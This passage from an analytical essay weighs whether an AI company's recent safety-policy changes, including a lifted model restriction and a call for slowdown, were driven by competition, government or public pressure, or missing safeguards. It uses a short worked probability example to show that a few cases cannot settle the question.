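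Government pressure could plausibly explain what Anthropic did in February, because the company complained of an anti-regulatory climate. But it was not simply giving way to Washington, since in the same week it lost its Pentagon contract rather than accept military uses it opposed. White House pressure does not explain the September call for a slowdown either. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns.

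But public pressure may have affected the timing of the call. It came a few days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic was also preparing to sell its shares.

Better safeguards may explain why the Mythos restriction ended, since Fable 5's filters let Anthropic sell a similar model. But Anthropic launched with deliberately broad filters instead of waiting for better ones, which suggests that it also wanted to avoid delay.

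A lack of good safeguards could also explain the February decision. Even a company without rivals could not have met a security standard that nobody yet knows how to meet. It could have paused until somebody worked out how, but pausing is much harder for a company whose rivals would pull ahead.

Three or four cases are too few to distinguish these explanations reliably. Suppose the competitive and non-competitive explanations start out equally likely, and each of the two policy changes was 80% likely under the first and 60% likely under the second. Observing both changes would raise the probability of the competitive explanation from 50% to 64%. If the Mythos restriction was 30% likely under the competitive explanation and 60% likely under the other, adding it would lower that probability to about 47%.

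The cases may not be independent, because they involve only two companies, which watch each other closely. They are also well known partly because they were controversial, and a developer that quietly kept a promise despite the delay would attract much less attention. Anthropic's references to competition are therefore better evidence of competitive pressure than the pattern of cases, although a company may prefer blaming its rivals to admitting that it no longer wants to pause.

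A more informative case may come soon. In an amended filing for its share sale on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. In version 3.0 of the policy, that threshold was meant to match the definition of the "highly capable" models covered by the first two promises about competitors. Anthropic has revised it three more times since, but if the link remains, the promises to delay could soon apply. A long delay with a rival close behind would be much stronger evidence against the competitive explanation than the Mythos restriction was.
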